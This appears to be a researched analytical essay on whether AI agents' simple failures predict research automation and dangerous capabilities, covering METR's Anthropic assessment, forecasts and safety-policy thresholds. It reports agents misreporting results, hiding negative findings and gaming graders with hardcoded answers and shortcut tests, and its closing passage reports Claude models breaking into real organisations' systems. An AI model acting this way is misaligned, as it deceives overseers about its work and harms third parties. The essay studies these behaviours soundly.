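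METR's tasks vary little, which is one likely reason for the null result. Almost all are software tasks that a computer can grade, so comparing them reveals little about the difference between checkable work and judgement. Similarly, height might hardly predict skill among professional basketball players, although it strongly affects who becomes a professional. The grader may also have misjudged some features, METR's estimates of human time are imprecise, and runs in which a model cheated counted as failures even if it could have done the task honestly.

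The researcher still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that familiar methods and steady feedback both help. METR has offered a similar explanation for agents' good results on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks. Those tasks have precise, checkable specifications, and companies may already train models on similar ones.

Greenblatt's claim therefore fits the large difference between checkable work and judgement, but nobody has shown that it predicts which of two software tasks an agent will fail. This makes ADeLe's logic harder to apply to research, because if 25 plausible features explain so little about a set of well-studied tasks, a forecaster who rates the demands of a new research job should expect some predictions to be wrong.

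### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than as the result of its own mistake.

People make mistakes like this too. For example, *Artificial Effort* set a length limit that may have lowered models' scores on counting zeros. But a researcher who sees that a fifth of the answers are blank would normally ask why before drawing a conclusion.

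Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task described what scientists had known before the paper and what they couldn't explain, but left out the paper's method and conclusions. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments on a computer, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Thirty tasks included a score to improve, while in the other 70 the agent had no feedback on whether it was making progress.

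The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and the software it uses to run code and manage files. Each combination attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total. Experts examined complete runs and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then searched all 800 runs for these patterns, using the agents' code, logs and data as well as their reports. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

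The judge found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of them. Six of the most common patterns were:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified a serious flaw but reported the same conclusion | 82.5% |
| Claimed too much and hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method didn't support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that differed from its code | 72.1% |
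| Took a shortcut, such as a test that couldn't fail | 69.0% |
| Measured something other than what the task required | 68.1% |

In one run, an agent was forecasting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would need. It found that the baseline it was comparing its method with was broken. A one-line change would have fixed the baseline, but the agent didn't make it and opened its abstract with the faulty comparison.

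Another agent worked on six problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. It beat the reference on four, but scored −12.1 on one of the others. The agent correctly identified that result as the main reason its average was low and tried once to fix it, without success. It then worked on a problem where it was already ahead, raising its result there from 0.38 to 0.79. That added about 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the −12.1 would have added about 1.

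These agents could spot errors but didn't act on them. In Epoch AI's experiment, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra never recognised the error. Software can make an agent respond to a flaw it has written down, but this doesn't help when the agent has missed the flaw.

Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning they don't reliably check their work, revise it when it fails the check, or question their approach. They attribute this to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. But in all eight, the agent reviewed its own report and didn't have to change it afterwards. That arrangement could partly explain the shared patterns, and the experiment didn't test an outside check.

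The figures also need some caution because experts found it harder to agree on patterns that involve judging an agent's thinking, including the one at the top of the table. There is also no comparison with human researchers working under the same conditions, so it is hard to say how unusual these failures are. People also exaggerate their results and hide negative ones, though few would submit a paper after writing that its central comparison was broken.

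Differences between the models suggest which problems might fade as capabilities improve. The judge found invented results in three of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs and 36 of Qwen3.7-Max's. But the total number of failures varied much less, from about 14 per run for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. Stronger models made up fewer results but were nearly as likely to make claims that their evidence didn't support. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, which the study didn't include, may do better, although Epoch AI's example shows that they still make such mistakes.

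### What research can work around

Whether a weakness holds back research automation depends on how much of the work uses the ability, and on whether a tool, another system or a person can supply it.

| Failure | Role in AI research | Possible workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters | Rarely matters | Write a program |
| Misreading clocks and pictures | Matters for some charts and image data | Use the underlying numbers |
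| Making claims that the data contradict | Affects most projects | Compare the report with the data automatically |
| Mistaking a set-up error for a finding | Affects most experiments | Have someone else inspect the set-up |
| Considering only one hypothesis | Affects the choice of experiments | Have people or other models suggest alternatives |

The first two are mostly inconveniences for AI research, whose results are largely numbers and text. Poor vision would be a bigger obstacle in a field such as microscopy, so how well a simple failure predicts AI's ability to automate research can depend on the field.

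Claims that contradict the data are a serious problem but may be fairly easy to catch. Fei and colleagues point out that the evidence is usually in the agent's own files. Software could check each number in a report against the logs, and block the report until the agent had dealt with any flaw it had identified.

An agent might learn to pass such a check without fixing the problem. In one task, an agent was supposed to learn from example data how to solve a set of equations. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one of the equations, so the agent submitted that formula and never looked at the data. In another task, the agent had to search for the best settings for correcting errors in a quantum computer. It wrote a working search program but made it return a stored answer unless someone switched the search on, which the grader never did. Both submissions could get good scores without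 doing the work the scores were meant to measure. An outside check is therefore useful only if the agent can't control it or find an easier way to pass.

A second model could also review the first model's work, but this helps less if both miss the same kinds of errors. A reviewer that catches 80% of all errors leaves 20%. If half of all errors are of a kind that neither model can detect, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 60% remain. This overlap is a real concern because the eight combinations tended to fail in similar ways.

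People can catch some of the remaining failures, but only by doing part of the research themselves. For a small experiment, a person may need only minutes to notice that a fifth of the answers are blank. But judging whether an agent overlooked a better hypothesis can take nearly as much thought as choosing one, and the logs won't contain an idea the agent never had. Such oversights are likely to limit automation for longer than mistakes that leave evidence.

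Some simple tasks might test the same abilities as research. In both the car-wash question and the case of GPT-6 Astra's blank answers, an obvious reading of the facts (a short distance, a failed run) was wrong because of a condition the model should have considered. If that resemblance is more than superficial, Li and colleagues' pairs of everyday questions, which test whether a model notices such conditions, should be better evidence of research ability than counting letters.

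The limited evidence so far gives little reason to think that a short test of this kind predicts how well a model does research. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people on those pairs, but it was also one of the models in Fei and colleagues' experiment, where even the best combination averaged about 14 failures per run. A model that can notice a hidden condition in a two-sentence question evidently won't always check and correct its work on a long project. A more direct test would be to plant an error in an experiment and see whether the model finds it and changes its conclusion.

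## Has research automation advanced while simple failures persisted?

Several people watched AI agents fail in early 2025 and concluded that full research automation was a long way off. Enough has happened since to check parts of those forecasts and see what AI did for research while the failures persisted.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* in March 2025, and many readers found it plausible. Most of those who estimated the chance that its overall picture was right said 60–80%.

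Part of the argument rested on failed agents. AutoGPT, a program from early 2023, had a language model set its own tasks and carry them out in a loop, with poor results. Ruthenis reasoned that if language models had any real capacity to act alone, even a crude program like AutoGPT would have brought it out. He took the fact that people kept trying to build better supporting software as further evidence that the capacity was missing.

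| Prediction in March 2025 | Situation in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks will not help much where success is hard to check | Models are still weaker at judgement tasks, though improving |
| More training will let agents work only slightly longer, at a steeply rising cost | Time horizons have grown about twentyfold, at an unclear cost |
| Rival views of AI's future will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Many experts moved towards a rival view in early 2026 |
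| Language models will not set off runaway progress, and the missing breakthrough will probably come in the 2030s | Not settled |

The prediction that failed most clearly was about how long agents can work. The best time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 17 hours, for Claude Mythos, in July 2026. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to only about four hours. Companies also increased their spending on training, so Ruthenis may still be right that longer horizons are expensive. At an 80% success rate, Mythos's horizon was only around three hours.

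His expectation about rival views soon proved wrong. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines did grow during 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The prediction about hard-to-check work has held up best. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR still found models weaker at judgement than at coding. Ruthenis had also left open what would follow if AI solved mathematics, so the proofs of 2026 don't count against him. He identified a real weakness, but AutoGPT's failure in 2023 was a bad guide to how long later agents could work.

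### Claude in Mt. Moon

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, also from early 2025, describes a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a game designed for children. On one attempt, Claude took 78 hours to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon. On the next, it had spent 24 hours there when the post appeared. Anthropic's chart showed Claude winning three of the game's badges in 35,000 actions. The post estimates that this many actions would take about 140 hours, whereas a typical player finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

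Poor memory was only part of the problem. Before the later attempt, Claude received a better system for keeping notes, which helped it find its way. But it then wrongly concluded that it had already got through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route. According to the post, Claude lacked executive function, the ability to set goals, rank them and keep track of them. The post concluded that human-level AI within two years would probably require "some new paradigm".

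Several readers thought the comparison with people was unfair. One had been stuck in the game's first room at age eight or nine, because leaving it requires standing on a carpet and pressing down. Another pointed out that games feel intuitive because their makers repeatedly test them on people and fix the places where players get stuck. The post's author replied that a stuck child tries new things, while Claude repeated the same few wrong moves for hours.

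Later models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, built up one very strong creature and used it to overwhelm opponents. One observer found this childish, though people who race to finish the game do the same. In January 2026, a forecaster still listed a *Pokémon* task among the things AI couldn't do but probably would by the end of the year. Later that year, someone who watched Claude Fable play reported that it took not much longer than an average player to beat *Pokémon Red*. Models reportedly still struggle to build a good team for matches against other people.

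Companies seem to have made much of this progress by extending an approach they already had, rather than by finding a new paradigm. Reasoning models such as o1 existed before Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to each of four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

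Models have evidently also become able to complete programming tasks that take people hours while still playing *Pokémon* badly. In early 2026, around the time of that January list, one sceptic conceded a bet about long software tasks because of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The post's two-year period runs until early 2027, so its doubt about human-level AI could still prove right.

### Which forecasts people remember

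These two forecasts are easy to find because they were detailed and widely discussed, so they are a poor sample of all the forecasts based on AI's failures. If 100 people had each predicted that a particular failure would last another year, and 70 were right, a collection of only the 30 wrong predictions would make failures look useless as evidence. At the start of 2026, a writer for The Argument, an online magazine, reviewed predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly "predictions-from-vibes" had done, but the writer also had to choose which predictions to review.

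Some people who doubted that AI would advance quickly were right about 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure based largely on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It estimated that AI's speedup of research was only about 17% of what the group had predicted for that point. The group said it had overestimated AI's help in early 2025 because it didn't yet know the results of an experiment by METR.

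In that experiment, experienced programmers worked on some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Someone who saw how clumsy agents were in early 2025 and inferred that they weren't speeding up experts would have been correct.

The same inference was a poor forecast of the following year. For programmers who returned for a later study, METR estimated that AI reduced the time they needed by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited programmers, the estimated reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed up this kind of work by late 2025. It also thinks the programmers and tasks missing from the later study may be those that AI speeds up most.

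People who extrapolated from trends instead of failures also made large errors. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. Within two months, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts were much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That prediction also seemed to have failed, but the case was ambiguous on closer inspection. Underestimating AI progress in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a forecaster gave too much weight to simple failures.

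### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most detailed outside evidence on research automation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

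METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The unreleased models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos, and improvement at the old rate otherwise.

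Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that models are getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

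A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check this guess. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what was holding research back. Mowshowitz suggests that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public index does, but METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

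The redacted details about bottlenecks would be especially useful for judging simple failures, because they might show which of AI's weaknesses slow Anthropic down. The public can see that a large acceleration coexisted with some basic weaknesses. In September 2026, while METR was at Anthropic, the best model on ClockBench still misread a third of the clocks.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

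### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure. A model may misjudge who led a piece of work if it sees the code and messages but not the conversation in which a person chose the idea. It might also give another version of itself too much credit. But if the same model applied the same standard in February and August, a constant bias would affect the increase between those months less than the level in either month.

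Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still led. The share could rise without saving anyone time if Claude ran many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

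Even so, the increase over six months was very large. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the first quarter of it was, but companies usually automate the easiest work first.

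### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026), who didn't work on METR's assessment, explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each contributes half of the usual pace and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total (1.5 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
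2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). A standard economic formula that gives the two equal importance is

progress = √(L × C).

With C unchanged, L has to rise fourfold to double progress and ninefold to triple it.

3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people would supply without AI.

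The answer depends heavily on step 2. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range would fall from 4–9 times to 2.7–4.8 times. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the speed-up of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report for themselves. These reports deserve some caution because METR found in experiments with programmers that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

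Thomas Kwa of METR approached the question from the amount of code that Anthropic produces, which had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the same kind of formula gives

speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that AI helps only with code. The true figure is higher if AI also helps with other work, and lower if people now use much of the extra code to try ideas that fail. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. There is strong evidence that AI helps individual researchers, but the gap between 2.8 and 12 shows how uncertain the size of that help is.

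### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the assessment the biggest reason. They forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

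They estimate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. They take the overall pace to be 1.9 times the old one and attribute 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, less than three months old, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

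| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

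The agreement between these dates offers only limited reassurance because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. The February estimate also relies on the small part of the model's range of predictions that matched what happened, and the forecasters couldn't firmly explain why the rest were wrong. The estimate moved later when they added the condition that AI's contribution was only 1.2-fold in May 2026. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

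These calculations rely on broad trends and don't directly include simple failures. That avoids giving too much weight to a miscounted letter, but it can also hide an important weakness. In the runs behind the February estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This level is inferred from the overall pace of progress. But in METR's direct tests, its researchers judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful. If AI's taste is worse than inferred, overall progress could stay fast for a while, then slow as research came to depend on taste.

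### When a weak spot becomes the bottleneck

An AI model doesn't have to be good at everything to do a lot of work. The *Pokémon* post mentions an estimate that Claude would have got about ten times further with hourly guidance from a person. Similarly, a researcher can choose the experiment, let an agent write and run the code, and look for signs that something went wrong.

This arrangement saves time only if checking is cheap enough. Say that a person checks every result and redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. If checking takes a fraction v of the time needed to do the task, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the person's average time is

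v + (1 − p).

If checking takes 20% as long as doing the task by hand and half the attempts succeed, the person spends 70% as long as before. At a 90% success rate, this falls to 30%. If checking takes 60% as long and only half the attempts succeed, the total is 110%, so the agent makes the work slower. A simple failure adds little time if it is obvious at a glance, but a rarer one that takes an afternoon to find can cancel out the benefit.

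Even when the agent is reliable at most of the work, the part it can't do limits the gain. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the total speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times.

| Work left unchanged | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
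|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Research can therefore go more than three times as fast even if a weakness keeps a fifth of the work from speeding up. But the weakness matters more as everything else gets faster. In the example, the unchanged part grows from 20% of the total time to about 71%. Making the fast part another ten times faster would raise the total speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while doing the slow part in half the time instead would raise it to 5.6.

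Companies can respond by moving people from the automated work to the slow part. This helps if several people can do the slow part at once, as with checking separate experiments. It helps less with choosing a single direction for a large project, or with waiting for a training run to finish. Research is also more flexible than the formula assumes. A team that can produce code with almost no effort can try ten rough versions of an idea instead of taking a week to decide which one to build.

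Kwa's figures on code show some of this flexibility. If researchers spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code always required the same amount of that work, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase means they have changed how they work, by doing less other work per line of code or by writing code they once would have thought not worth the effort.

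Full automation is a harder test because no one remains to make up for AI's weaknesses. The formula assumes that people still do the work AI hasn't sped up. If AI can't do an essential 1% of the research and a company no longer has researchers to do it, the research stops at that step instead of speeding up a hundredfold. A weakness that people hardly noticed while supervising the work could then stop the whole process.

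The AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is less strict than this. It compares AI working alone with excellent people working without AI. AI could therefore qualify while choosing worse experiments than people would, as long as its choices were tolerable and it worked fast enough to make up for the bad ones. A company with such an AI might still keep some human researchers, because AI and people together could do better than either alone.

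Anthropic's research has sped up while people still lead most of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that weaknesses in current models won't halt progress soon, but it covers only one company and one year. It also doesn't show whether AI could keep up the pace without the people who now choose its problems and catch its mistakes.

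## How far should a simple failure move a forecast of a dangerous capability?

Anthropic's research has sped up while its models still make elementary mistakes, so such mistakes can't rule out a dangerous capability, though they may be some evidence against one. Suppose a forecaster thinks full research automation is equally likely to be near (within two years, say) or distant, and then sees a leading model fail a simple task. How far the forecast should move depends on how much more likely that failure was if automation is distant than if it is near.

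### Two expectations for the same failure

Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(failure if distant) / P(failure if near),

where the odds are the chance of "distant" divided by the chance of "near". The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method. In the first pair, a model counts the letters in a word. In the second, it runs an experiment that its own mistake has made invalid, as GPT-6 Astra did when it set its output limit too low. Both start from even odds.

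| What the forecaster sees | Chance if distant | Chance if near | Likelihood ratio | New chance of "distant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the letters | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Counts them correctly | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Misses its invalid result | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Notices its invalid result | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |

The miscount barely changes the forecast because the forecaster expected it whether or not automation is near. The AI's failure to notice the invalid result lowers the forecast a lot, but still leaves a 27% chance that automation is near, which is too high to ignore if automation would be dangerous.

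With these numbers, successes move the forecast further than failures do, so someone who hears only about miscounted letters misses the more informative evidence. But a correct count should matter much less if the developer trained the model on that exact question, since a developer could do that whether automation was near or distant.

Choosing realistic percentages is the hard part. Past models can help, because a failure that both strong and weak research models often make must have a ratio close to 1. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, invented results were 12 times as common in Qwen3.7-Max's runs as in Claude Opus 4.8's, so finding one in an unlabelled run would favour Qwen over Opus by 12 to 1. Claims that went beyond the evidence were common in both models' runs, so they would be weak evidence of which model had produced a run. Their frequency may also be a reason to raise the 30%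 in the table, since it shows that even strong models often mishandle their own results.

People who start from different forecasts can also revise them by different amounts in response to the same evidence. After METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress, reports making only minor changes.

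### Ten failures with one cause

A forecaster who sees ten failures may be tempted to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio ten times. Starting from a 50% chance of "distant", ten miscounted words would raise that chance to 63%, and ten missed errors would raise the odds to about 18,000 to 1.

This is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether automation is near or distant, seeing one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose a single flaw in how a model reads text causes every miscount. Once the first miscount reveals the flaw, we would expect the other nine whether automation was near or distant, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the forecast stays at 51%. Likewise, the forecast stays at 73% if a model misses ten invalid results because it never checks for blank answers.

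Real failures usually fall between these extremes. The altered riddles and the car-wash question look different, but a model could fail both because it is bad at resisting familiar answers. Someone who has already seen a model fail the riddles should be less surprised when it fails the car-wash question and move the forecast less.

How people found a failure also matters, because a count of failures from a fixed set of questions can be strong evidence even when a single viral example is almost worthless. Suppose users try 1,000 independent questions on a model that fails 1% of them if automation is distant and 0.5% if it is near. In either case, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that automation is distant, learning only that somebody found a failure should raise it to about 50.2%. Learning that the model failed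 exactly ten of the 1,000 questions should raise it to about 87%.

### What counts as below a threshold

AI companies make a related judgement under their safety policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A past version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

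*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the current threshold for research automation. Anthropic could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could observe or expect two years' worth of progress in a single year. The second way also requires that AI's contribution to research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

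Companies and their reviewers use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model is below such a threshold. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's role in research. METR also ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a competition to train a small language model quickly. In February, Anthropic had supported its claim of very low risk with research evaluations, monitoring for acceleration, and a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the claim.

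A claim that a model is below the threshold is a claim about the most it can do. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but one failure shows only what the model did on that occasion, with particular instructions and software. To get from a failure to a safe conclusion, a company would need to show three things:

1. Research automation requires the ability that failed.
2. The model still lacks that ability when skilled people try hard to bring it out.
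3. No tool, second model or person can make up for it.

Failing to count letters doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and even failures on research tasks may not be enough to show that. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. It also misread nuanced instructions in some difficult tasks, and in a separate research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on.

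METR still couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities from these tests. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on the overall trend and information from Anthropic, as well as on the model's failures.

Tests can also become too easy to support a claim of inability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based evaluations. Once a model passes nearly all the relevant tests, the company needs research tests hard enough to show where the model's abilities end. Strange mistakes about a clock or a car wash can't replace those tests, though a company might be tempted to cite them.

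### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

The second route to Anthropic's threshold depends on the company's rate of progress, so Anthropic can meet the threshold even if no single model can replace its researchers. The August risk report shows that whether it has met the threshold can be a close judgement. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible.

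In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and no list of simple failures could settle whether the right number was 1.97 or 2.

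In its legal filings for investors, Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

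The day before, Anthropic had published the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the filing covers the company's expected progress.

Cotra had gone further on 6 November, arguing from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The drawback of waiting for clear measurements is that by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on expectations. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, and the filing doesn't name the future models Anthropic has in mind or give expected dates for them.

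Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Zinner describes plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for security threats from people and AI systems, and assess models' alignment more systematically. An absurd mistake by Mythos 5.2 would be no reason to delay these precautions, because Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold even though it already treats that model as below it.

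### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

In biology and chemistry, the usual concern is that a model could help a person develop a weapon. The person can count letters, read clocks and do the physical work, so a model's failures on many simple tasks would do little to reduce the danger. Forecasters need to know whether the model has useful knowledge that the person lacks.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers some older evidence about how hazardous knowledge relates to general capability. The researchers used principal component analysis to give each model a general capability score, then measured how closely it correlated with results on safety benchmarks. One benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. More capable models generally did better on it, which made them look more dangerous.

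A model's general capability therefore probably predicts its hazardous knowledge better than its performance on any one simple task does. This fits the later factor analyses, in which academic knowledge usually rises with other abilities. But the correlation doesn't show how dangerous a given model is. Answering questions about a subject is also easier than guiding someone through practical work in it. The models in that study are also now very old.

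Some failures are more relevant to biology than to AI research. A model that misreads scientific images, as even the best ones sometimes do, might give poor help in a laboratory. This could reduce the danger from a user who can't spot the mistake, but an expert might only need the model's advice on other parts of the work.

Risk can also change while a model's abilities stay the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's assessment for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. Neither a benchmark score nor a simple failure would have revealed the gap.

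### Break-ins by models that misjudged their surroundings

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence that poor judgement and dangerous skill can coexist. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside company. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

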